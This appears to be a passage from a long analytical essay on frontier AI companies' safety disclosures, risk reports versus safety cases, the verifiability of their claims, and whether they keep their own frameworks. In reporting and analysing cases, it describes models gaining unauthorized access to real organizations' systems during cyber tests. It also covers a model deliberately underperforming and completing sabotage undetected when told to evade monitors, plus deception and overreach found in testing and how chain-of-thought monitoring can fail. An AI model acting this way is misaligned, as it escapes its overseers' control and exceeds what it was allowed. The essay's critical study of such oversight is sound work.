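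Legislators can also take the choice away by making disclosure compulsory. AI companies have a mixed record on this. Rob Wiblin reports in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests or to report incidents. The case for disclosure is strongest when a model already exists and the company is free to keep quiet about it. Publishing is then plainly better than silence, provided the document doesn't mislead.

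The main benefit of honest disclosure is that outsiders can find faults. Mowshowitz learned from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the company could no longer use its usual methods to rule out the next danger threshold for autonomous research, and had gone ahead on the basis of a survey of its own employees (*Claude Opus 4.6*). In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of a later model, he objected that the autonomy tests were fully saturated, with models scoring near the maximum, and said he saw no sign of a fix. He could not have made either complaint about a company that published less. He also wrote that everyone else's process was worse than the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6.

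Outsiders can also quote published disclosures back to the company. When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in 2026, for instance, readers could compare the new promises with the old. Fortune (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor, Kokotajlo urged its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning readable. By the end of November, Pachocki had called for shared measures of progress and of monitoring, and OpenAI had proposed that the first common threshold concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Outsiders can't tell whether the pressure caused the proposal, but defenders of disclosure would predict this order of events.

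The claim that critics reward silence has some support too. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google gave only a brief overview of its tests of Gemini 3 Pro and withheld many of the results, while Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 ran to 150 pages, though it also left out some results. A journalist looking for damaging sentences will find more of them in 150 pages. Lawyers read these documents as well. When Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, his filing relied on what the defendants "admit" and "concede" about their product. A company lawyer who read the filing would have a reason to recommend shorter reports.

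If defenders value publication because it lets outsiders find faults, they can't object when outsiders announce those faults. But they can fairly ask critics to judge a silent company at least as harshly as one that publishes, and to treat a withheld result as probably bad. Mowshowitz comes close to this when he compares Google and Anthropic.

### What honesty requires

A company can mislead readers without writing a false sentence, mostly by leaving things out. For a disclosure to count as honest, the company has to do at least the following:

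- Report unfavorable results, especially where the new model did worse than the old one.
- State how sure it is, and why. "We found no way past the filter" is a weaker claim than "there is no way past the filter", and usually the only one the company can support.
- Name what it did not test.
- Identify who approved the release, and whether anyone objected.
- Mark what it has changed since the last version, in the document and in its own rules.
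- Admit when it broke a rule or a safeguard failed, and correct the admission if it was incomplete.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 shows why developers should mark changes to their disclosures. The card opens with a dated list of corrections, most of them trivial, such as a score that went from 70.7% to 70.6%. But one entry changes a promise about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 to a promise about "all future frontier models". Anthropic says the new wording matches its original commitment. Without the list, hardly anyone would have noticed that the promise had become narrower.

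Anthropic also corrected an incomplete admission in 2026. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. In August, Anthropic staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, containing a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, finding the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. It would hardly have been possible for people to read 9.2 million transcripts,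 but Anthropic was relying on Claude to report on the conduct of Claude models.

### Astra and Opus 5.5

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, includes two pieces of bad news among its seven points. Astra reached the "Critical" level for hacking skill, the highest in OpenAI's framework, and it is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring relies heavily on the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it acts. Astra has more control over this text than Sol did and is less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without getting caught, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks undetected.

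That is an unfavorable result, and OpenAI states its limits fairly. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text. The overview's wording is less balanced. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust" and "significantly safer", but describes its monitorability only as having "decreased". The longer model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial".

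A more serious weakness is that OpenAI uses its alignment results to reassure readers about the loss of monitorability, but the overview doesn't explain how far those results depend on monitoring. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behavior in the Codex simulation. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and on the detection rate, the probability that the monitor flags misbehavior when it occurs. If the detection rate fell by half, the number of flags would fall by half with no improvement in conduct. A drop that large seems unlikely in ordinary use, since a monitor has access to what the model does as well as what it writes.

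The overview does worse on the remaining requirements. It does not name anyone who approved the release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the general procedure, in which a group of internal leaders makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The overview does not say what the group recommended for Astra. It also does not list anything that OpenAI left untested, or mention the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI has discussed elsewhere.

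Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports several regressions in its executive summary. In tests of the model as an agent, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. It also did worse than Opus 5 in longer conversations about surveillance and influence operations. The wording is careful in places where it would be easy to claim too much. Anthropic says it has "not found evidence" of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of talking the model out of its safeguards), and that it has temporarily widened its safety margin, which causes more false alarms.

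Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), gives a sunnier picture than the August risk report. The post names two outside testers, METR and Frontier Design, and reports the best score so far on the company's broadest alignment test. It mentions in half a sentence that this testing "still has limits". The risk report is more specific about those limits, and lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. In Mowshowitz's account of the Opus 4.6 card, one internal team criticizes another's findings, then the matter goes to a responsible scaling officer and finally to the chief executive, who "decides whatever he wants".

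### When an admission is good evidence

OpenAI's statement that Astra is harder to monitor is more credible than its statement, on the same page, that Astra is better aligned, because few companies have any reason to admit to a fault they don't have. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a company whose model has become harder to monitor admits this 50% of the time, and that a company whose model has not says so by mistake 1% of the time. The admission is then 50 times as likely if it is true, and a reader who started at even odds ends up 98% confident. Now suppose that a company with a better-aligned model announces the improvement 95% of the time, and that a company without an improvement announces one 50% of the time, because its tests are weak or it picked the flattering ones. The announcement is only 1.9 times as likely if it is true, and the same reader ends up about 66%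 confident.

The admission did hurt OpenAI somewhat. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* treated the safety disclosures as more consequential than the improvements OpenAI was advertising, and Gizmodo called the safety card "not reassuring" on monitoring. The admission would have done less harm if the fact was going to come out anyway, and the press was already reporting that Astra used a looped design, in which a model can do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. The Critical rating for hacking is weaker evidence of candor because it also serves as advertising.

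A company's admission of small faults may be only weak evidence that it isn't hiding a serious one. A company with a serious fault to hide has a motive to admit small ones, because readers who see it being frank will take its silence on other subjects as a good sign. Suppose a company with nothing worse to hide admits its small faults 90% of the time, and a company that is hiding something worse does so 80% of the time. A reader who starts out 50% confident that there is nothing worse should be only about 53% confident after seeing the admissions.

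OpenAI tested a new monitor by replaying situations in which one of its models had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI reports that the ones it missed were all of low severity. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the judgment of severity matters most, and readers have to take it on trust, as they do whenever a company grades its own failures.

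Admissions are worth more when they concern the main danger. In April 2026 Anthropic called the risk from misaligned models "very low", and the Opus 5.5 card calls the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". The change in wording is small and unquantified, but it raises the company's central estimate of the risk, which is the direction it would least like. Admissions are also worth more when an outsider is about to see the records. METR was due to receive transcripts when Anthropic found its fourth incident, so keeping quiet would have been risky as well as dishonest.

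### Risk reports or safety cases

Supporters of disclosure disagree about what form it should take. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) favors safety cases because developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, would rather have companies gather all the significant evidence about risk, whichever way it points. His ideal report covers incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews, and risks that nobody has enough evidence to rule out, but it need not reach a verdict. Outsiders without a financial interest would check the company's redactions and say publicly whether these removed evidence of danger.

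Greenblatt worries most about the effect on the writers, because researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so. He expects that a company without a good safety case would very likely go ahead anyway, which puts the writers under pressure to make a bad one look good.

Greenblatt also sets out the best objection to his own view. Under a safety-case rule, missing evidence counts against the developer, who has failed to show that the model is safe. In a risk report, the same gap can read as "no compelling evidence of risk", and the developer has a lot of control over whether anyone finds such evidence. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof. But he predicts that an emphasis on safety cases will mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing this out won't lead anyone to act. As a compromise, he proposes putting the safety case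 inside the risk report, where reviewers can attack it.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog doubted that a different label would change what people write. Engineers have had this argument before. Haddon-Cave (2017), who reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, complained of a culture of "paper safety" and recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

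Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and left out much of the method. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe because its engineers made careful decisions all the way through, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Most safety cases for AI start when the model is finished, and their argument is that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing wrong. In March 2026, six months before Astra, Feakins and colleagues published a list of questions a company should ask before it develops a new architecture, including whether better performance is worth a chain of thought that people cannot read.

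They also think Greenblatt's complaint applies to this shortened version rather than to a proper safety case, which collects evidence of risk throughout development. That is a fair reply about method, but it doesn't answer his point about pressure. A company that has kept thorough records since the first design meeting can still be three weeks from launch with a weak safety argument and no regulator to reject it.

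OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 take up part of this program for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's recommendations include tamper-proof records of what agents do and live monitoring that can pause a training run automatically. Mowshowitz's summary adds that people should write down their objections in advance, and that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve the work. He thinks the full list would be "miles ahead" of current practice but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

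The guidelines do not require safety cases. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", and the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside the company or by the public, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. By the standards of Feakins and colleagues, OpenAI is right to start during training but wrong to treat training separately from use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) comes closer to the older practice. It says that the company has now introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release.

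Greenblatt expects evidence of risk to move people more than the lack of a good argument for safety. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found deception and overreach supports this a little. But it is one case, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

In practice, the two forms have started to merge. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. The misalignment section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured like a safety case, with eight numbered claims such as "Threat modeling is sufficient". It then lists ways the assessment could be wrong and includes Claude's review of the assessment. The commenter was probably right that the name matters little. Both Greenblatt and Feakins and colleagues could find what they want in a document like this, but they would still want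 to know what happens when one of the eight claims fails.

### Candor and danger

A company can be entirely honest about a danger and still create it. Persuasion's *AI Companies Aren’t Evil. But They Are Reckless* (2026) makes this objection about Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody outside Anthropic had a say in building the model, withholding it or choosing the partners who would use it. A few weeks after the announcement, the public learned that unauthorized users had gained access.

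Robinson's resignation makes the objection harder to dismiss. According to Mowshowitz, Robinson was the lead writer of the Astra system card, which Mowshowitz regards as one long warning to anyone who reads it properly. Even after writing it, Robinson was not persuaded that OpenAI had the danger under control, and he left because he thought the companies were not being nearly careful enough. He says that in three and a half years, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

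Defenders of disclosure reply that people can't act on a danger they haven't heard about. A customer who reads that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors has a reason to limit which systems it can access. This argument holds for readers who have a choice. Explaining the risks of an operation, for example, doesn't make it safer, but the patient can then refuse it. But most of the people a frontier model might harm are not customers and have no such choice, so disclosure helps them only if someone with power over the company reads it and acts.

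The company's own leaders have that power, but they have reasons not to act alone. When OpenAI proposed its limits in November, it said that pausing its most capable models in September had hurt it competitively. It wants common standards so that a developer can be cautious without falling behind its rivals.

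## Can outsiders check what the companies claim?

Defenders value disclosure largely because it lets outsiders find faults, so their case depends on how much an outsider can check. A claim is verifiable if an outsider can confirm or refute it using what the company released with it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposed ways for developers to support verifiable claims. Its many co-authors included people who now disagree about the companies, among them Khlaaf and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

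### Counting checkable claims

Two papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning tried to count how many claims meet a standard of this kind. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 documents by 12 developers. He used a six-field rubric to judge whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. About 13 of the claims (21%) passed. The others failed mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or outsiders had no access to what they would need to repeat it.

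Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were picked at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The audit covers roughly four claims per document, and some system cards are more than two hundred pages long, so the result depends heavily on which claims were chosen. The standard is also strict, since a developer can fail it by leaving out a detail that a determined reader could find elsewhere.

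Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined a larger sample of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment, taken from 68 model cards on Hugging Face (similar to system cards but usually shorter) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. On a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy, 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

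Mahule gives a range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure, calculated by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data and measuring how much the result varies. The range is almost exactly what the textbook formula gives for 412 unrelated claims. But these claims came from only 92 documents, and someone who writes one vague claim will probably write several, so the real uncertainty is likely larger. The sample is also weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular, because anyone can post a model card on Hugging Face and the HELM reports come from outside researchers with no product to sell.

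The 21% and 38.1% figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that one group of developers is more honest than the other, or that things are getting better or worse. Chaudhury asked whether a reader could validate a claim, while Mahule asked how much support it had. If a company states that its model refused 97% of harmful requests and prints a full table of results, a grader might reasonably call the claim well supported, although nobody without the requests could repeat the test. The two studies also used different documents and scales. Comparing figures within Mahule's sample is safer because they share a scale, and there the safety claims had less support than the claims as a whole.

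The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, whether or not anyone can check it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the model's effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were in the middle, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a sign that large companies want to avoid a bad score but have little reason to seek a good one.

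The 17-point drop overstates how much companies reduced their disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a transparency report for the index also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that write their own reports tend to score considerably higher than those that leave the work to the index team, as Anthropic did in 2025. Part of the drop does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the best scorers, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

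The most useful finding for safety claims in Wan and colleagues' index is that companies run a wide range of evaluations on their main models but give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may be repeating memorized answers, and readers can't tell this from its score.

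### One claim about biological weapons

The failures that Chaudhury counted are easier to see in a single claim. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", which placed o3 just below the "High" threshold in OpenAI's framework.

STREAM, a published checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, has 28 items in six groups. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the o3 report and to the reports for Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. McCaslin had led the work on the checklist, which came out after all three reports, so the companies were sitting an exam they had not seen. Taking the o3 claim through the six groups gives roughly this result:

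- Relevance to the threat. OpenAI named the danger, but it gave no sample question and did not say which results would have put o3 over the threshold.
- Construction of the test. For one of its tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI stated that it had used a version in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer.
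- Elicitation, meaning the effort to draw out everything the model can do, with tools, repeated attempts and good instructions. None of the three companies described this fully.
- Performance. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. OpenAI gave no margin of error.
- A baseline. OpenAI did publish human scores for comparison on this test, which Google did not.
- Interpretation. None of the three companies set out concrete conditions under which it would have given up its conclusion.

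When SecureBio ran its harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had probably hidden an improvement. Whether the nine-point difference reflects a real improvement depends on the number of questions. For chance to be an unlikely explanation, the difference would have to exceed about eight points with 300 questions, or 13 with 100.

A more serious problem is that OpenAI's published results seem to conflict with its conclusion. OpenAI reported four biology tests. It described one as close to saturation, and o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three, according to Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch (*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, mid-2025). OpenAI may have had a good reason for its conclusion, for instance that answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing the work. But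 it didn't give the reason, so readers couldn't assess it.

To make the claim checkable, OpenAI would have had to report the version of each test, the number of questions and runs, the tools and attempts it allowed, and a pass mark chosen before testing began. If the pass mark had been "worse than human experts", o3 would have failed at least three of the four tests, and OpenAI would have had to explain why it still considered the model below the threshold. Outsiders still could not have rerun the private tests, but they could have checked whether the conclusion followed from the results.

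### From a score to a conclusion

Stein-Perlman found the same missing step at other companies. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear abilities, and shared results from six multiple-choice tests with no human scores beside them. Reed and colleagues later added the human scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (In one of these comparisons the humans had taken a harder version, which flatters the model.)

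Anthropic was no clearer about Claude Sonnet 4. It said the model stayed below its thresholds of concern for biological weapons, but *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that the company mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests the decision depended on. For one group of three hacking tests on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported only "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that had already passed two of them.

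Scores can also be too low because of poor elicitation by the company. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, counting one attempt per task. The score was about 0.72 when the model was allowed several attempts. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation and raised the result on one set from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman admits cherry-picking these examples, so they show how wrong a reported score can be but not how wrong scores usually are. Readers of a system card also have trouble judging how wrong its scores are, because companies don't disclose most of their elicitation.

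By August 2025 the argument had changed. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were now conceding that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, and claiming that safeguards would prevent misuse. The companies supported this claim very unevenly. OpenAI and especially Anthropic published a reasonable outline of their filters with fairly good evidence that these were hard to defeat. DeepMind's report included almost no information about its safeguards. xAI said it had "deployed filters" without explaining what they did or how well they worked.

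### The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Simula based its criticisms of Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a comparison with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. It didn't test the models. Besides the benchmark results that outsiders cannot reproduce and the sevenfold rise in compromised safety research, Simula reports that Mythos 5 was worse than before at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, and at handling the risk of self-harm.

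Simula found similar limits in the cards from OpenAI and Google, and comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave more information than either competitor about how its models compare with others and about contamination, the accidental use of test questions in training. But it had stopped publishing some of the details about contamination.

Anthropic's announcement of the two models is a good example of the reassuring presentation that Simula objects to. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", and referred readers to the card for details. This can be true despite the sevenfold rise, because an overall level can hide a change in one of its parts. If a company averages fifty kinds of misbehavior and one rises from 1% to 7% while the others stay the same, the average goes up by about a tenth of a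 percentage point. Someone who read only the announcement would think that little had changed, but anyone relying on the model for safety research would want to know about the sevenfold rise.

Simula also objected to a background safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. With such a safeguard in place, outside testers can't tell whether a poor result reflects the model or the safeguard. In a changelog dated two days after the card, Anthropic noted that the card had described an initial version of the safeguard. The revised text describes one that passes the request to an Opus model.

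Fable 5 was still awkward to test. Benchmark comparisons like those in *The Batch* rely on the named model giving the answers, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, evaluators had to search the logs to find out when this happened. Those who connected to the model directly got a refusal, which they could count as a failure to measure the model alone or send to Opus 4.8 to measure the product. They couldn't test Mythos 5 at all without special access like the British government's. For about two and a half weeks in June, outsiders could run neither model because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with an export order that the US government lifted on 30 June, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

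### Who ran the test, and on what terms

A complete description of a test may still leave out who ran it. "We found no way past the filter" is stronger evidence if specialists tried for two months than if two employees tried for an afternoon. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report include a short standard account of who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work.

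Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outside assessors. On each point, a report got 0 for saying nothing and up to 2 for covering it thoroughly. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Only three reports gave any information about choosing and paying auditors, and it mostly concerned people hired to supply human scores for comparison. No report stated what would make its results out of date, although companies often keep changing a model after testing it.

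The outside assessors disclosed no more than the companies did about how assessors were selected and paid. All the reports in the sample from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI scored zero on this point. This doesn't suggest that anything improper happened, but readers who trust an assessor because it is independent would want to know who paid it.

Audit cards require a company to fill in each box but don't ensure that what it writes is true, a weakness Staufer and colleagues acknowledge. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) raises the same problem with laws on training data, and argues that consumer and privacy agencies probably lack the expertise to investigate misleading disclosures. Still, a specific false statement is easier to expose than a vague one, and an employee who knows it is false may be less willing to sign it.

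### What has to stay secret

The companies' main defense for withholding details is that some would help attackers and others would reveal trade secrets, and both claims are sometimes true. A set of good questions about making a biological weapon, with the model's best answers, would itself be dangerous. Publishing a private test can also ruin it, because later models may be trained on the questions. The dispute over Mythos Preview was partly about software flaws that nobody had repaired yet.

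However, the defense justifies withholding much less than companies do. Most of the details a reader needs to judge a result describe the test and would be of little or no use to an attacker.

| Detail | Danger in publishing it | What the company can publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers about weapons | High | One example with the dangerous parts removed |
| Prompts that defeat a safeguard | High until the company fixes the weakness | How many people tried, for how long, and how many succeeded |
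| Unrepaired software flaws | High | The number checked, the false-alarm rate, and hashes of the reports |
| Training data and methods | Mostly commercial | Whether the test questions appeared in the training data |
| Number of questions and runs | None that is apparent | No substitute needed |
| Error rates | Slight, since a high miss rate may encourage attackers | A range, if the exact figure is sensitive |
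| Pass mark fixed in advance | Slight, since developers or models may aim for it | A hash before the test and the figure afterward |
| Who ran the test, who paid, and what access they had | None to security | Roles or organizations, if individuals need privacy |

Of the details that are harmless to publish, error rates are the least clear case. If a company reports that its filter misses 4% of dangerous requests, an attacker learns that it may be worth trying again. But attackers can find this out by sending such requests themselves, which customers and regulators can't responsibly do.

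Announcing a pass mark carries a different risk, because the company may train its model to land just on the right side of it, and a model that recognizes the test might aim there by itself. The company could instead write the pass mark down before testing and publish only a hash of the document, as Anthropic did with its software flaws. It would have to add some random text to the document first, because otherwise anyone could hash every number from 1 to 100 and see which one matches. Once the results are in, it would publish the document so that outsiders could confirm the mark hadn't changed.

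Companies have already shown that many of these details are safe to publish, because one company often publishes what another leaves out. Google gave margins of error for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. It's hard to see how a margin of error would help an attacker. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 checklist items in their summary were at least partly satisfied somewhere in the three reports, but the best-documented single test in the o3 report satisfied only 11 of the 20 that applied to it. The companies could close much of that gap by copying one another.

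The commercial half of the defense has a similar problem. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, yet Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on nearly every indicator where OpenAI did, and on others too. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can publish a great deal and stay in business, but this is weaker evidence. IBM sells mainly to other companies, which can ask for documentation before they buy, and it may have less to lose from being copied. Companies may also withhold details of their training data to avoid copyright lawsuits, a reason they mention less often. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case, and a list of sources would help future plaintiffs.

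Companies can share details that really are dangerous with selected outsiders instead of publishing them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggested giving sensitive information only to groups trusted to protect it, including government. It also said that discretionary disclosure is less useful than regular disclosure in a standard form (NTIA's guidance on AI system disclosures). Under the European Union's code of practice, officials can request certain documentation and must keep it confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors who would read non-public material and publish only their conclusions. STREAM counts a withheld detail as reported if a third party has attested to it.

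A company that says "we can't publish the questions" has given a good reason for withholding them, but not for withholding the number of questions.

### True claims and checkable ones

The 79% of claims outside Chaudhury's 21% may still be true. Meta's hacking tests were too badly flawed to support its conclusion that the model lacked dangerous hacking skills, but Stein-Perlman thinks that conclusion was correct.

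Readers can also have good reason to believe one claim over another when they can't check either. Companies have said very little publicly about how well they protect their models' weights from theft. In 2025 DeepMind said it had reached the second of five security levels on a scale from RAND, a research organization. It offered no evidence, but Stein-Perlman found the claim entirely credible, presumably because it was modest. xAI said, also without evidence, that it could keep out any motivated thief not backed by a state. Stein-Perlman found this very implausible, noting that even Google doesn't claim to be that secure. In both cases, outsiders had to judge by the company's record and how much it claimed.

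A claim can also be checkable without being useful to readers. Anyone can confirm a model's score on a public test of general knowledge, but the score has little bearing on whether the model will deceive the person using it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that existing technical verification methods leave loopholes for dishonest developers, so people end up trusting a process they shouldn't. For instance, a developer might prove that it ran a certain test on a certain model, even though the test was a poor one.

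The share of verifiable claims would be a bad target for companies. Suppose a system card contains ten results that anyone can reproduce and thirty warnings that rest on the staff's judgment. A quarter of its claims are checkable. If the company deletes the warnings, the figure rises to 100%, but the card becomes much less useful. Under such a target, one of the first sentences Anthropic would cut is the one that raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low".

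## Do companies follow the processes they publish?

System cards include test results, but outsiders usually have only a company's word that it kept a promise to test every new model or hold back a dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, concludes that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks "remain limited". Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little of the relevant information, and no standard outside audit exists. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for paying an independent party to check compliance, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had by then promised to do.

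The available evidence often doesn't distinguish between three kinds of failure. A company can break a rule, rewrite it shortly before it would apply, or word it so loosely that nothing would count as breaking it. Suppose a restaurant promises to throw out fish after two days. It can serve the fish on the third day anyway, or change the limit to four days on the second evening. Or it could have promised from the start only to keep fish "as long as appropriate". Customers eat old fish in all three cases, but an inspector who checks against the current rule will only catch the first.

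### Broken rules

The best-documented breaches are small, and Anthropic reported them itself. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its website still lists the lapses (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason in writing before it answered. In one domain, the tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

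Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for three days. Its new policy extended the deadline from three months to six, and it concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It explained that rushing had made the tests worse, which may well be true. But a rule won't constrain the company for long if the company loosens it after every miss.

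Critics make a more serious allegation against xAI. In August 2025 the company published an unusually clear limit: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher thinks that losing control is, if anything, a bigger risk with models that act on their own, as coding models do. The reply also fits poorly with the wording of the limit, which as of December 2025 covered "system deployment" and made no exception for coding models.

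xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. To distinguish 49% from 50% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 9,600 questions, so this was barely a pass. In June 2026 xAI replaced the number with a promise to decide whether each risk was acceptable, and it published no account of the change, as Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found by comparing the two versions. Within about ten months, xAI had apparently broken its limit, narrowly met it and then made it impossible to break.

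Google's case is harder to judge. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

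If so, Google misdescribed its product for a week, but it may still have kept its promise to test. Only Google has the records that would settle the question, which are those showing which model answered users that week and when Google ran its tests. Similar disputes can depend on how a framework is worded. OpenAI, for example, defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its own framework "ambiguous".

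### Rules that nothing could break

Google DeepMind's framework sets a threshold for models that speed up AI research. An earlier version described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version, in 2025, refers only to "historical rates". The "2x" was only an example, but it gave outsiders a figure to measure against. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds, which may be true of others, but nobody could now show that a model had crossed this one.

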